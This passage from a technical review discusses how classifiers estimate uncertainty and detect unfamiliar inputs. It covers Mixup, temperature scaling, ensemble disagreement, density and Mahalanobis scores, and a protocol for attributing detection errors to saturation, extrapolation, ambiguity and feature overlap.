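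They propose Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images with their labels mixed in the same proportions. Where cats and dogs overlap, many blends combine the two, so the network can't lower its loss by predicting either one with certainty. For a theoretical version that blends more than two images at a time, the error stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the overlap or the number of classes. This limit holds only under extra conditions, including wide gaps between classes that don't overlap.

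The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. In one test with two overlapping classes, where an ideal classifier would be right about 67% of the time, the reported loss was 3.73 after temperature scaling and 0.75 with Mixup. The 3.73 can't come from the best temperature, because a very high temperature would give both classes 50% and a loss of only 0.69. On CIFAR-100 without added label noise, the reported loss of 5.50 after temperature scaling is also worse than the 4.61 that equal probabilities would give. The temperature fitting probably failed in these cases, so the results exaggerate the advantage of Mixup over a well-chosen temperature.

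### Labels from many people

When several people label each image, their votes estimate the probabilities that the classifier should give. Suppose that, for every image in a test set, 60% of annotators choose one class and 40% choose another. A classifier that gives the majority class a probability of 1 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero when scored against the majority labels. Comparing its probabilities with the votes shows that it should have given the majority class a probability of about 0.6.

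*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* makes this comparison with two datasets. CIFAR-10H has an average of 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements for each pair of sentences on whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The study fitted one temperature to single labels and another to half of the human votes, then compared their Brier scores on the other half:

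| Test data | Increase in Brier score from using single labels | Temperature from votes divided by temperature from single labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, three ResNets | 0.002 to 0.003 | 1.3 |
| ChaosNLI, six language classifiers | 0.045 to 0.134 | 2.2 to 3.5 |

Temperatures fitted to votes were always higher than those fitted to single labels. On images the difference hardly mattered, because people mostly agree about CIFAR-10 pictures. The difference was much larger on language, but the kind of label may not be the only reason. ChaosNLI's sentence pairs were selected for their ambiguity, and temperatures fitted to single labels could be badly calibrated on them even against the majority label. For one classifier, switching to the temperature fitted to votes reduced the ECE against the majority label from 0.241 to 0.041. If single labels had been the only problem, the temperature fitted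 to them should already have been reasonably well calibrated against the majority label.

Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, also did worse when fitted to single labels. The study concludes that the problem grows with model size, but the evidence is weak. On images, the increase was only from 0.002 to 0.003, and the order reversed in one half of ChaosNLI.

### Measuring disagreement between networks

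An ensemble offers a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty without human votes. Its members are networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. If the data determine the answer, they should all learn it, and if the data don't, their answers may differ. With M members, the entropy of their averaged probabilities splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + disagreement

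Here pₘ is the list of probabilities from member m, p̄ is the average of these lists, and H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ is the entropy. The first part is the members' average entropy, which estimates class ambiguity. The disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, and estimates lack of knowledge. Hofman and colleagues still use this decomposition in their 2026 benchmark, with ten members. With two members and two classes, it works as follows:

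| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entropies are in nats (natural logarithms). The first two rows have the same average probabilities, so the average alone can't distinguish two members that both split their probability between the classes from two that predict different classes with certainty. Every measure in the last row is zero, even if the image belongs to neither class.

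The decomposition is reliable only if the ensemble members' own probabilities are. If each member has fitted single labels where cats and dogs overlap, one may assign a blurry picture probabilities of (1, 0) and another (0, 1). The formula then counts this difference as lack of knowledge, although more data of the same kind would not reduce people's disagreement about the label.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives some evidence that a classifier needs a separate training signal to estimate ambiguity. In a language classifier with several output layers, removing the part trained to estimate ambiguity reduced the correlation for ambiguity from 0.785 to 0.356. The correlation for lack of knowledge, which the model estimates from disagreement among its output layers, stayed the same.

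### What ensembles improve

Averaging the members' probabilities never makes an ensemble more confident than its members are on average, where confidence is the highest probability assigned to any class. This helps when the members are overconfident. If they are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, averaging makes the ensemble underconfident. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that ensembles have consistently done better than approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks, but that their advantage narrows once the members are calibrated.

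Mukhoti and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for ensembles. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, averaged the results over 25 runs, and measured AUROC on three unfamiliar collections:

| Score | Accuracy | ECE | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.85% | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Five networks, entropy of the average | 96.6% | 0.76% | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |
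| Five networks, disagreement only | 96.6% | 0.76% | 97.2% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| One network, feature density | 96.0% | 0.85% | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

The ensemble improved the results in every column but did not solve the problem. Using disagreement alone helped on only one of the three datasets, probably because CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous images that could distort the total entropy. The density score did about as well as the ensemble while using only one network, though that network had to be trained with spectral normalisation.

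*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) offers a reason for these gains. A network's answer to an input that the training set covers poorly depends partly on which examples the set happened to include and partly on the randomness of training. Varying only the starting weights and the order of the examples captures just the effect of training randomness, which appeared to be the larger of the two in the paper's experiments.

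### When the members agree for the wrong reason

Disagreement depends on how loosely the training data determine the network, and more familiar data can reduce it without teaching the network anything about unfamiliar images. The Gaussian last layer of Kristiadi and colleagues, which limits confidence far from the data, shows the effect. If its covariance shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples, so does the variance of the lead. Take an unfamiliar image with an average lead of 6 whose standard deviation is 12 after training on n examples:

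| Training examples | Standard deviation of the lead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| n | 12 | 0.69 |
| 10n | 3.8 | 0.91 |
| 100n | 1.2 | 0.99 |

Li, Lu and colleagues observed this tightening in practice. They took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a Gaussian last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a model with ordinary weights. They argue that if disagreement measured unfamiliarity, unlimited familiar data would leave no unfamiliar inputs.

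That argument is slightly too strong, because familiar data may never determine some of the weights. If a feature is zero in every training image, a million more such images won't help determine its weight, so an unfamiliar image that activates the feature would still produce disagreement. The tightening affects unfamiliar images whose features vary in the same directions as the training features, and those are the images for which a detector is most needed.

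Many systems save computation by attaching several output layers, called heads, to one shared set of features. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* how such heads tend to learn nearly the same function. They added a penalty that makes the heads' activations less correlated, and compared these heads with ones whose weights they had only forced to point in different directions. On familiar images, the variance of the heads' predictions rose from 0.00005 to 0.0093, while ten separate networks had a variance of 0.0221. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.135 to 0.090, but the separate networks reached 0.035.

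More varied heads can't recover a difference that the shared features have lost, because each head gives the same output for any two inputs with the same features. Better features often mattered more than varied heads in these experiments. Replacing a small convolutional network with a Wide ResNet raised the AUROC of ordinary heads on house numbers from 0.70 to 0.85, while forcing the heads' weights apart changed it by less than 0.03 on either network. Even separate networks may lose the same differences if they are trained on the same labels.

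Some designs produce agreement even between fully separate networks. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks in which each layer combines information from connected items, such as papers linked by citations or neighbouring points on a road map. On classification tasks, an ensemble of five raised the probability of the correct label by less than 1% on average, compared with about 20% in earlier studies of computer vision. Using ten members instead of five made almost no difference. The members had different weights but made nearly the same predictions.

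Vieira and colleagues explain this with a bound for networks that predict a value for each item. If the members fit the training labels exactly, then

V ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

where V is the variance between members, summed over all items, and ρ is a limit on how much predictions differ between neighbours. E_min is the smallest such difference that can fit the labels, and λ is small if some items are poorly connected to the training items. All the members give the same answers at the training items, so if predictions change little from one neighbour to the next, the members can't move far apart in between. The bound describes a limit on disagreement, and low disagreement doesn't make the answers right. When predicting traffic speeds, the ensemble had a worse loss (2.39) than a constant guess with a fixed uncertainty (1.37), while a Bayesian version of the same design did slightly better than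 the guess (1.32).

Members can also agree because they have all seen too few examples of a class. In *Not All Confusion Is Equal*, Huang and Mayer (2026) analysed a detector that identifies aircraft types in satellite images, using 16 random draws from a Gaussian last layer. The detector never chose the rarest type, the ARJ21. Disagreement among the draws between the ARJ21 and the catch-all class was only 0.084, because nearly every draw scored the ARJ21 lower. Disagreement was 0.387 for the A220 and A350, which the detector confused despite their very different sizes. More training examples could help in both cases, but disagreement would identify only the confusion between the A220 and A350.

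### Running the test

The test needs three measurements on the same inputs: how much people disagree about the label, how much separately trained networks disagree, and how rare the features are. People should be able to answer "none of these", since otherwise they would have to label a picture of a shoe as a digit. Each image needs more than a few votes, because when people are evenly split between two classes, three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time, while ten will all agree only about 0.2% of the time.

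The networks should share their training data and differ only in the randomness of training. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) warns that several medical-imaging studies instead used models from cross-validation, in which each model trains on a different part of the data. Disagreement between those models reflects both the randomness of training and the examples each model was missing.

For each measurement, "high" can mean higher than on 95% of the held-out familiar images that people label unanimously:

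| Human disagreement | Network disagreement | Rarity of features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The classes are ambiguous |
| Low | High | Low | The network has too little training data near this class boundary |
| Low | High | High | The input is unfamiliar, and the training data don't settle the answer |
| Low | Low | High | The input is unfamiliar, but all the networks treat it the same way |
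| Low | Low | Low | The answer is probably reliable; if it is wrong, the class may be too rare or the features may overlap |
| High | High | Low | The classes are ambiguous, and the networks may have fitted single labels |

In the first row, the softmax probabilities should resemble the votes. If the networks all give one class a probability near 1 instead, the remedy is to train on the votes or with Mixup, as changing the temperature may not be enough. More single labels won't settle a question on which people disagree. In Huang and Mayer's example, more data can't separate the A330 from the Boeing 787 by size, because their size distributions overlap almost completely. Details of their appearance might still distinguish them.

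In the second row, more examples of the two confused classes should help. In the fourth row, adding networks to the ensemble is unlikely to help, and the density score is the better detector. For an error in the fifth row, it is useful to count the training examples in the correct class. Huang and Mayer's measure of a starved class had a correlation of 0.997 with one divided by that count, so the count alone is nearly as informative.

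An input with rare features may still belong to one of the classes. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that in DUQ, an ambiguous digit may lie between two clusters and far from the centre of both. Blur can also move a familiar object's features away from the clusters. In *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025) use the Mahalanobis distance to measure degraded input, although it is usually read as a measure of lack of knowledge. They estimate lack of knowledge from the nearest neighbours and other local properties of the features. Their system switches to a larger model only when the lack-of-knowledge score is high and the degraded-input score is not, since a larger model can't restore detail that the camera failed to capture. Human labels distinguish the two causes of rare features, because most people will still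 name the class of a slightly blurred truck but will answer "none of these" for a shoe.

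## Dividing the errors among the causes

Several causes can affect the same network at once. An engineer who knows how much of the error each one causes can decide whether to replace the score, which takes little work, or the features, which usually means retraining. Two groups have tried to measure these shares, and their methods give different results for feature overlap.

### Subtracting one score from the next

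Pearce and colleagues switched from one uncertainty score to another, each immune to one more cause, and recorded how much detection improved at each step. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets: MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (the photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each network, the other four datasets served as the unfamiliar images. They computed the AUROC of three scores:

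- the entropy of the softmax probabilities;
- the same entropy after dividing all the logits by 10, which undoes saturation;
- a density score from a Gaussian mixture, a model that describes the training features as a set of bell-shaped clusters, with as many clusters as classes.

The differences between these AUROCs give the shares, in percentage points:

saturation = rescaled entropy − entropy

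extrapolation and ambiguity = density − rescaled entropy

overlap = 100 − density

The middle line relies on a difference between the two kinds of score. Entropy flags an image only if its features lie near a boundary between classes, while a density score flags anything outside the training clusters. Most images that entropy flags should therefore have low density too. The density score also flags images that lie outside the clusters but far from any boundary, which are the cases of softmax extrapolation. Class ambiguity is counted in the same share because it also makes entropy a worse detector. Pearce and colleagues assign all the remaining error to overlap, which no score computed from the features can detect.

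| Training data | Entropy | Rescaled entropy | Density | Saturation | Extrapolation and ambiguity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 96.3% | 99.5% | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 88.7% | 88.7% | 98.5% | 0.0 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 0.0 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 85.7% | 89.3% | 0.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
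| Average | 88.4% | 88.4% | 92.6% | 0.0 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

In the Fashion MNIST row, entropy has an AUROC of 88.7%, which is 11.3 points short of perfect. Rescaling the logits doesn't change this, so saturation accounts for none of the gap. The density score raises the AUROC to 98.5%, so extrapolation and ambiguity together account for 9.7 points (subtracting the rounded figures gives 9.8). Overlap accounts for the last 1.5 points.

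One copy of the paper has 0.7 for CIFAR-10's overlap. This must be a misprint for 10.7, because 100 minus 89.3 is 10.7 and the average of 7.4 is correct only with that figure. The table's caption also wrongly lists cause 1 (saturation) as the dominant cause in ordinary training, although saturation accounts for 0.0 points on every dataset in the table.

### Is overlap the larger cause?

Pearce and colleagues conclude that overlap is a bigger cause than extrapolation. The averages support this, but they depend heavily on which datasets are included. Extrapolation and ambiguity have the larger share for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and overlap has the larger share for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Without CIFAR-100, the averages are 4.7 points for extrapolation and ambiguity and 4.9 for overlap. That difference is negligible, since the entropy AUROCs for three of the remaining four datasets have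 standard errors of 1.1 points. If Fashion MNIST is left out instead, the averages are 2.8 and 8.9.

The choice of starting score also matters a little. Softmax confidence gives an average AUROC of 87.7%, and switching to entropy adds 0.7 points that can't be attributed to any of the causes. On CIFAR-100 the switch adds 2.0 points, as much as the share for extrapolation and ambiguity.

The order of subtraction makes no difference in this table because rescaling changed nothing. It would matter for a network that Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures of bean leaves. Its AUROC was 98.2% with entropy, 99.0% after rescaling and 100.0% with density. Subtracting in that order attributes 0.8 points to saturation and 1.0 to extrapolation and ambiguity together. But the density score also avoids saturation because it doesn't use the softmax, so going straight from entropy to density would attribute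 all 1.8 points to extrapolation and ambiguity. Even the 0.8 points may not be due to saturation alone, because dividing the logits by 10 can also reorder images that never saturated.

Each share is also a net change, which can hide errors that the new score introduces. Suppose entropy ranks 85 of 100 pairs correctly, and the density score fixes eight of the other 15 but misranks four of the 85. The AUROC rises from 85% to 89%, so subtraction gives 4 points for extrapolation and 11 for overlap. But entropy ranked four of those 11 pairs correctly using the same features, so overlap may not explain all 11 errors.

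A share can come out negative, even though no cause can explain a negative amount of error. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, DDU's density score did 9.6 points worse than an ordinary network on unfamiliar images close to ImageNet, which would make the share for extrapolation and ambiguity −9.6 points. This is only an illustration, because the two networks were trained differently.

### How the density model and the data affect the shares

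Pearce and colleagues tuned the Gaussian mixture by varying the shape and number of its clusters, the number of features and the constant added to each variance. They kept the settings with the highest AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, which a detector in use would not have for tuning. This tuning raises the density AUROC, which increases the share attributed to extrapolation and reduces the share attributed to overlap.

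A poor fit has the opposite effect. Pearce and colleagues also tried kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every training example, and it did consistently worse. If they had used it for the table, they would have attributed a larger share of the same networks' errors to overlap.

The CIFAR-100 figure is the most doubtful for this reason. The mixture had 100 clusters, and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so each cluster had about 500 images to determine its shape in 512 dimensions. Five hundred images can't vary in all 512 directions. In the directions where they don't vary, the estimated variance is just the added constant, 0.00001. Some of the 17.5 points may therefore come from a badly fitted mixture.

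The choice of unfamiliar data also affects the shares. SVHN (house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits) both show the digits 0 to 9. If a network trained on SVHN gives a handwritten 3 the features of a 3, it has generalised correctly, but the subtraction counts this as overlap. Such cases may explain part of SVHN's 6.8 points.

Ambiguity would matter much more with different training data. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues reported an AUROC of 84.0% for softmax entropy when they trained on Dirty-MNIST, which includes ambiguous digits, and tested on images of clothing. Pearce and colleagues trained on ordinary MNIST and measured about 94% on the same clothing images. The networks differed, but the comparison suggests the ambiguous digits lowered the AUROC by around 10 points. The subtraction would combine this loss with the loss from extrapolation, although ambiguity and extrapolation need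 different remedies.

The loss in AUROC also isn't proportional to the amount of overlap. If the familiar and unfamiliar feature distributions share a fraction s, the unavoidable loss is at least s²/2, by the limit derived earlier. An overlap of 10% reduces AUROC by at least 0.5 points, which is MNIST's entire remainder. CIFAR-10's remainder of 10.7 points is consistent with an overlap of up to 46%.

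### Separating overlap from a poor choice of score

The remaining errors in the 2021 results are of two kinds. Some unfamiliar images have the same features as familiar ones, while others have different features but the density score doesn't separate them. Li and colleagues measured the two kinds separately in 2025, using four networks trained on ImageNet (two ResNets and two Vision Transformers) and three collections of unfamiliar images (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist).

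Researchers started with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class centre. They then trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, and tested it on held-out images. Because no real detector has such labels, this classifier's AUROC estimates the best separation between the two groups that the features could allow.

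Between these two measurements, they computed the Mahalanobis distance again using only some directions in feature space. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. They applied it to the familiar and unfamiliar features together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. A difference between the two groups adds variance along the direction that joins their averages, so this procedure tends to keep the directions that separate them. The error then splits into three parts:

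irrelevant features = AUROC with selected directions − AUROC with all features

other avoidable error = AUROC of the linear classifier − AUROC with selected directions

inseparable error = 100 − AUROC of the linear classifier

For example, if the three AUROCs are 75%, 87% and 94%, irrelevant features account for 12 points, other avoidable error for 7 and inseparable error for 6. The 2021 method, with the Mahalanobis distance as its density score, would assign all 25 points to overlap.

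In the real networks, selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the Vision Transformers, this gain accounted for nearly all of the avoidable error. Much of the apparent overlap in these networks is therefore a failure to weight the right features.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a network trained to classify newsgroup posts, with the group on Mac hardware left out of training. A linear classifier trained with labels separated the Mac posts from the rest with an AUROC of 91%, but the better of two distance scores reached only 57% on the same features. Subtracting that 57% from 100% would attribute 43 points to overlap, although at most about 9 are inseparable.

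Another of Balachandran's results is relevant to the largest overlap figure in the 2021 table, CIFAR-100's 17.5 points. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the linear classifier reached 95.3% and the better distance score reached 63.5%. This network had been pretrained on ImageNet, unlike the ResNet-18 in the table, so the figures don't carry over exactly, but they make it plausible that much of the 17.5 points is avoidable.

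Avoiding that error in practice is harder, because the best directions depend on the unfamiliar data. In one Vision Transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Li and colleagues also tested two methods that try to discount irrelevant features using familiar data alone, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM. On the Vision Transformers, these did little better than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes no better.

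Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, had more success with familiar data alone. They applied principal component analysis to the training features and discarded the directions with little variance before computing each score. This broadly improved detection in convolutional networks, and a version with separate directions for each predicted class improved it in fine-tuned Vision Transformers. An engineer can therefore remove some of the harm from irrelevant features without examples of the unfamiliar inputs the network will receive.

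### What the linear classifier can miss

The linear classifier's error is better read as an upper limit on the inseparable part, because the classifier can draw only flat boundaries. Li and colleagues overstate the result when they describe this error as irreducible for any score based on the features. Suppose there is one feature, with values of −1 and 1 for familiar images of two classes and 0 for unfamiliar images. A linear classifier ranks half the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images correctly, for an AUROC of 50%, while the distance to the nearest class centre separates the two groups perfectly.

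A high AUROC from a linear classifier can also mislead if two collections of photographs differ in camera, cropping or file compression as well as content, because the classifier may be using those differences instead of the content to separate them. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces an inflated gain in detection to this kind of difference. As a control, you can train the same classifier to separate ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes. If it does nearly as well there, it probably recognises the collection rather than the new classes.

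A linear classifier trained with labels can also separate familiar classes from each other, because their features differ, as those of cats and trucks do. Separability therefore doesn't show that a class is novel. In Balachandran's experiments, linear classifiers separated classes that the network had trained on from the other familiar classes with an AUROC of at least 96%.

### Why a better density model can detect worse

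The subtraction method assumes that the Gaussian mixture is close to the true density of the familiar features. Even an exact density wouldn't make the remainder equal to overlap, however. The best possible ranking of images uses the ratio

density among unfamiliar images / density among familiar images

and a model of the familiar images supplies only the denominator.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single feature. Familiar values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The detector models the familiar values as a Gaussian with variance 1 and centre m, and treats values far from m as unfamiliar. The middle column below gives the average log-likelihood lost by comparison with the true density:

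| Centre m | Loss of fit | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85.5% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 91.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Far below 0 | Grows without limit | 92.1% |

The ratio of the two densities rises steadily with the feature, so the best ranking treats larger values as more unfamiliar and has an AUROC of 92.1%. Ranking by the exact density of familiar values does worse because it also flags values well below 0, where unfamiliar ones rarely occur. Moving that density's centre to −1 or to 1 worsens the fit equally, but −1 improves detection while 1 makes it no better than chance. Worsening the fit therefore helps only if you know where the unfamiliar values will be.

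With the exact density, the subtraction method would assign 14.5 points to overlap in this example. Only 7.9 of them are unavoidable.

The same happened with real features. Li and colleagues modelled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance, the model behind the Mahalanobis distance. They then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The fit to familiar images got worse at every step, while the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD kept rising.

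Balachandran explains this by comparing how the two distances measure the gap between the groups. If their averages differ by Δᵢ along direction i, and familiar features have variance λᵢ in that direction, then

Mahalanobis: separation = Σᵢ Δᵢ² / λᵢ

Euclidean: separation = Σᵢ Δᵢ²

The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so it gives less weight to directions in which familiar images already vary a lot. If unfamiliar images differ in those directions, noise from the other directions dominates the distance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4, and familiar and unfamiliar images differ along it by 6 on average, which is three standard deviations. Another 100 directions each have a variance of 0.01, and the two groups don't differ along them. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 101 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of 14, and is only 9 higher on average for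 unfamiliar ones, so the AUROC is about 67%. The squared Euclidean distance averages 5 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of 5.7, and is 36 higher on average for unfamiliar ones, so the AUROC is about 97%.

The advantage reverses if the groups differ by three standard deviations along one of the other 100 directions, and no fixed distance can suit both situations. The Mahalanobis distance still gives about 67%, but the Euclidean distance is barely better than guessing. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that Euclidean nearest-neighbour scores fail in this case, where the difference lies in directions with little variance among familiar images.

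In Balachandran's experiments, moving the covariance towards the identity improved AUROC in most settings, by up to 8 points, but the full Mahalanobis distance did slightly better in a minority of them. These experiments used measurements of how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off, not the features themselves.

### When a better fit helps

A better-fitting model isn't always worse at detecting unfamiliar images. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined 44 ImageNet networks and found that the Mahalanobis distance fails mainly in networks whose features don't form Gaussian clusters of similar shape. At the usual threshold, a SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in NINCO. A Vision Transformer whose features fitted the Gaussian assumptions well accepted only 31.3%, though its accuracy was lower, at 84.5%.

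In the SwinV2 network, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than the Gaussian model predicts. Images with long feature vectors received large distances and those with short ones small distances, whether or not the images were familiar. Müller and Hein divided every feature vector by its length before fitting the model. For SwinV2, a measure of how much the classes' variances differ from the shared variance then fell from 0.26 to 0.12. Detection improved consistently across the 44 networks.

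This is consistent with the ResNet-50 experiment, which kept the features the same and changed only the model of them. Normalisation changes the features and removes a source of irrelevant variation. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) also found that performance depends strongly on the geometry of a network's features, and it offers a rule for choosing how much to normalise using only familiar data. In the subtraction method, one division during preprocessing can therefore move a large part of the error out of the overlap column.

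Even a perfect density model gives different answers for features than for their logarithms. Pearce and colleagues fitted their mixture to the features themselves for the ResNets, but to the logarithms of the features for their fine-tuned networks. Taking logarithms of positive features loses no information, but it multiplies each image's density by the product of its features, which can change how the images rank by density. The share of errors assigned to overlap would then change even though the actual overlap hasn't. The ratio of the two densities stays the same, because both are multiplied by the same factor.

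Modelling whole images instead of features causes similar problems. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites earlier work showing that density can be misleading even when the model describes the familiar images perfectly. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes part of the problem to high-density regions so small that they contain almost no probability. For example, a model trained on images of clothing can have a sharp peak of density around handwritten digits, which are simpler images, but almost never generate a digit.

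Li and colleagues trained models of this kind on photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models that fit the faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond some point a better fit lowered the AUROC. They also tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and this one failed badly on Textures because it could often accurately restore noisy texture images it hadn't trained on.

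### What pre-training and scale change

Pearce and colleagues repeated the subtraction with an EfficientNet-B1, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it separately on five datasets (satellite images, slides of colorectal tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves), each time using the other four as unfamiliar data. The density score had an AUROC of at least 99.9% on all five. On average, saturation accounted for 0.3 points, extrapolation and ambiguity for 0.2, and overlap for 0.0.

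Li and colleagues also found inseparable error in a far larger network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14. It was the largest of the 12 networks they compared on ImageNet-OOD, and it still had more than 5 points of inseparable error, as estimated with the linear classifier. Irrelevant features also caused errors at this scale, since selecting the best directions closed much of the gap between the best usable score and the linear classifier.

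The two methods measure different things, but that can't explain why their results differ. A density AUROC near 100% rules out substantial overlap even if the density model is poor, so the EfficientNet result holds for those datasets. The 5 points for DINOv2 are only an upper limit.

The main difference is how closely the unfamiliar data resemble the training data. A slide of tissue differs from a bean leaf in colour, texture, scale and subject, so almost any general-purpose feature will separate them. ImageNet-OOD contains everyday photographs much like those in ImageNet, and only the class of object is new. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they studied unrelated datasets and that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data.

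More recent networks show the same contrast. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) used DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, without further training. With the large version of DINOv3, a Mahalanobis score that needs no class labels was nearly perfect on many small benchmarks. But when the familiar data was 200 ImageNet classes, the score's AUROC was 90.8% on NINCO and 86.5% on SSB-hard, two collections of closely related classes.

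The choice of score did matter less there as the model got larger. The average gap between the Mahalanobis score and a more elaborate one, ReSCOPED, shrank from 9.3 points with the small version of DINOv3 to 3.7 with the medium and 0.5 with the large. But both scores could be missing the same differences, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the remaining error comes from overlap.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured closeness directly, using distances between image collections in the features of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. For each training set, they sorted the unfamiliar collections into near, middle and far groups. SVHN was in the middle group for CIFAR-10 but the far group for Tiny-ImageNet. In convolutional networks, scores based on the top class's lead over the others did best on near data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more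 competitive on data further away. A subtraction on far data would therefore tend to assign more of the error to extrapolation than one on near data, even for the same network.

The distance between unfamiliar data and the training data doesn't show how much of the error comes from inseparable features and how much from a poor score. Balachandran originally reported that the gap between the supervised classifier and the best distance score grows as the unfamiliar data get closer, with a correlation of −0.79 between the gap and distance. But the measure of distance was a detection score, so the argument was circular. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035, and Balachandran retracted the claim.

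Pre-training can also make the test images more familiar than they seem. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet classifiers and found that softmax confidence generally detected unfamiliar images better in more accurate networks. Above about 75% accuracy, the pre-training data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy, but ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on its classes. The many dog breeds in ImageNet may partly explain the EfficientNet's success with pets, but they wouldn't explain its success with tissue slides.

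Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit, as Yang and colleagues found with narrow datasets, so some pretrained networks may have an overlap share above 0.0.

### A protocol for dividing the errors

A combination of the two methods avoids most of these problems:

1. Collect several unfamiliar sets, ranging from near to far. Remove images that fit a known class, and check whether the pre-training data included the rest. Split each set and the held-out familiar images into one half for training and selection and another for measurement.
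2. Compute the AUROC of the softmax entropy from 32-bit logits and again from 64-bit logits at the same temperature. The gain is saturation.
3. Fit several density and nearest-neighbour scores to the training features, with and without normalising their length. Choose the best using different unfamiliar sets from the one under test. Its gain over the 64-bit entropy is extrapolation and ambiguity.
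4. Train a linear classifier and a small nonlinear one on labelled features from the first halves, choose between them without using the second halves, and measure the AUROC there. The gain over the density score is error from a poor choice of score. What remains is the upper estimate of overlap.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 without the familiar images on which people disagree. If the gain in step 3 shrinks, ambiguity was responsible for part of it.

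Suppose the four AUROCs are 84%, 85%, 90% and 96%. Then saturation accounts for 1 point, extrapolation and ambiguity together for 5, a poor choice of score for 6, and overlap for at most the remaining 4. The 2021 method would have attributed 10 points to overlap. If removing the ambiguous images reduces the 5 points to 2, ambiguity accounts for most of the 5.

The shares should be reported for each unfamiliar set, with ranges obtained by resampling the images, since an average over sets can reverse the verdict. Some results indicate a fault in the measurement itself:

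| Result | Likely problem | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An AUROC well below 50% for a density score | The "unfamiliar" class was in the training data | Remove the class and fit the score again |
| A negative share | The later score is worse than the earlier one | Try another density score before naming a cause |
| A near-perfect classifier in step 4 but a density score near 50% | A class from the training data, or a difference in only a few directions | Remove the class from the data used to fit the score |
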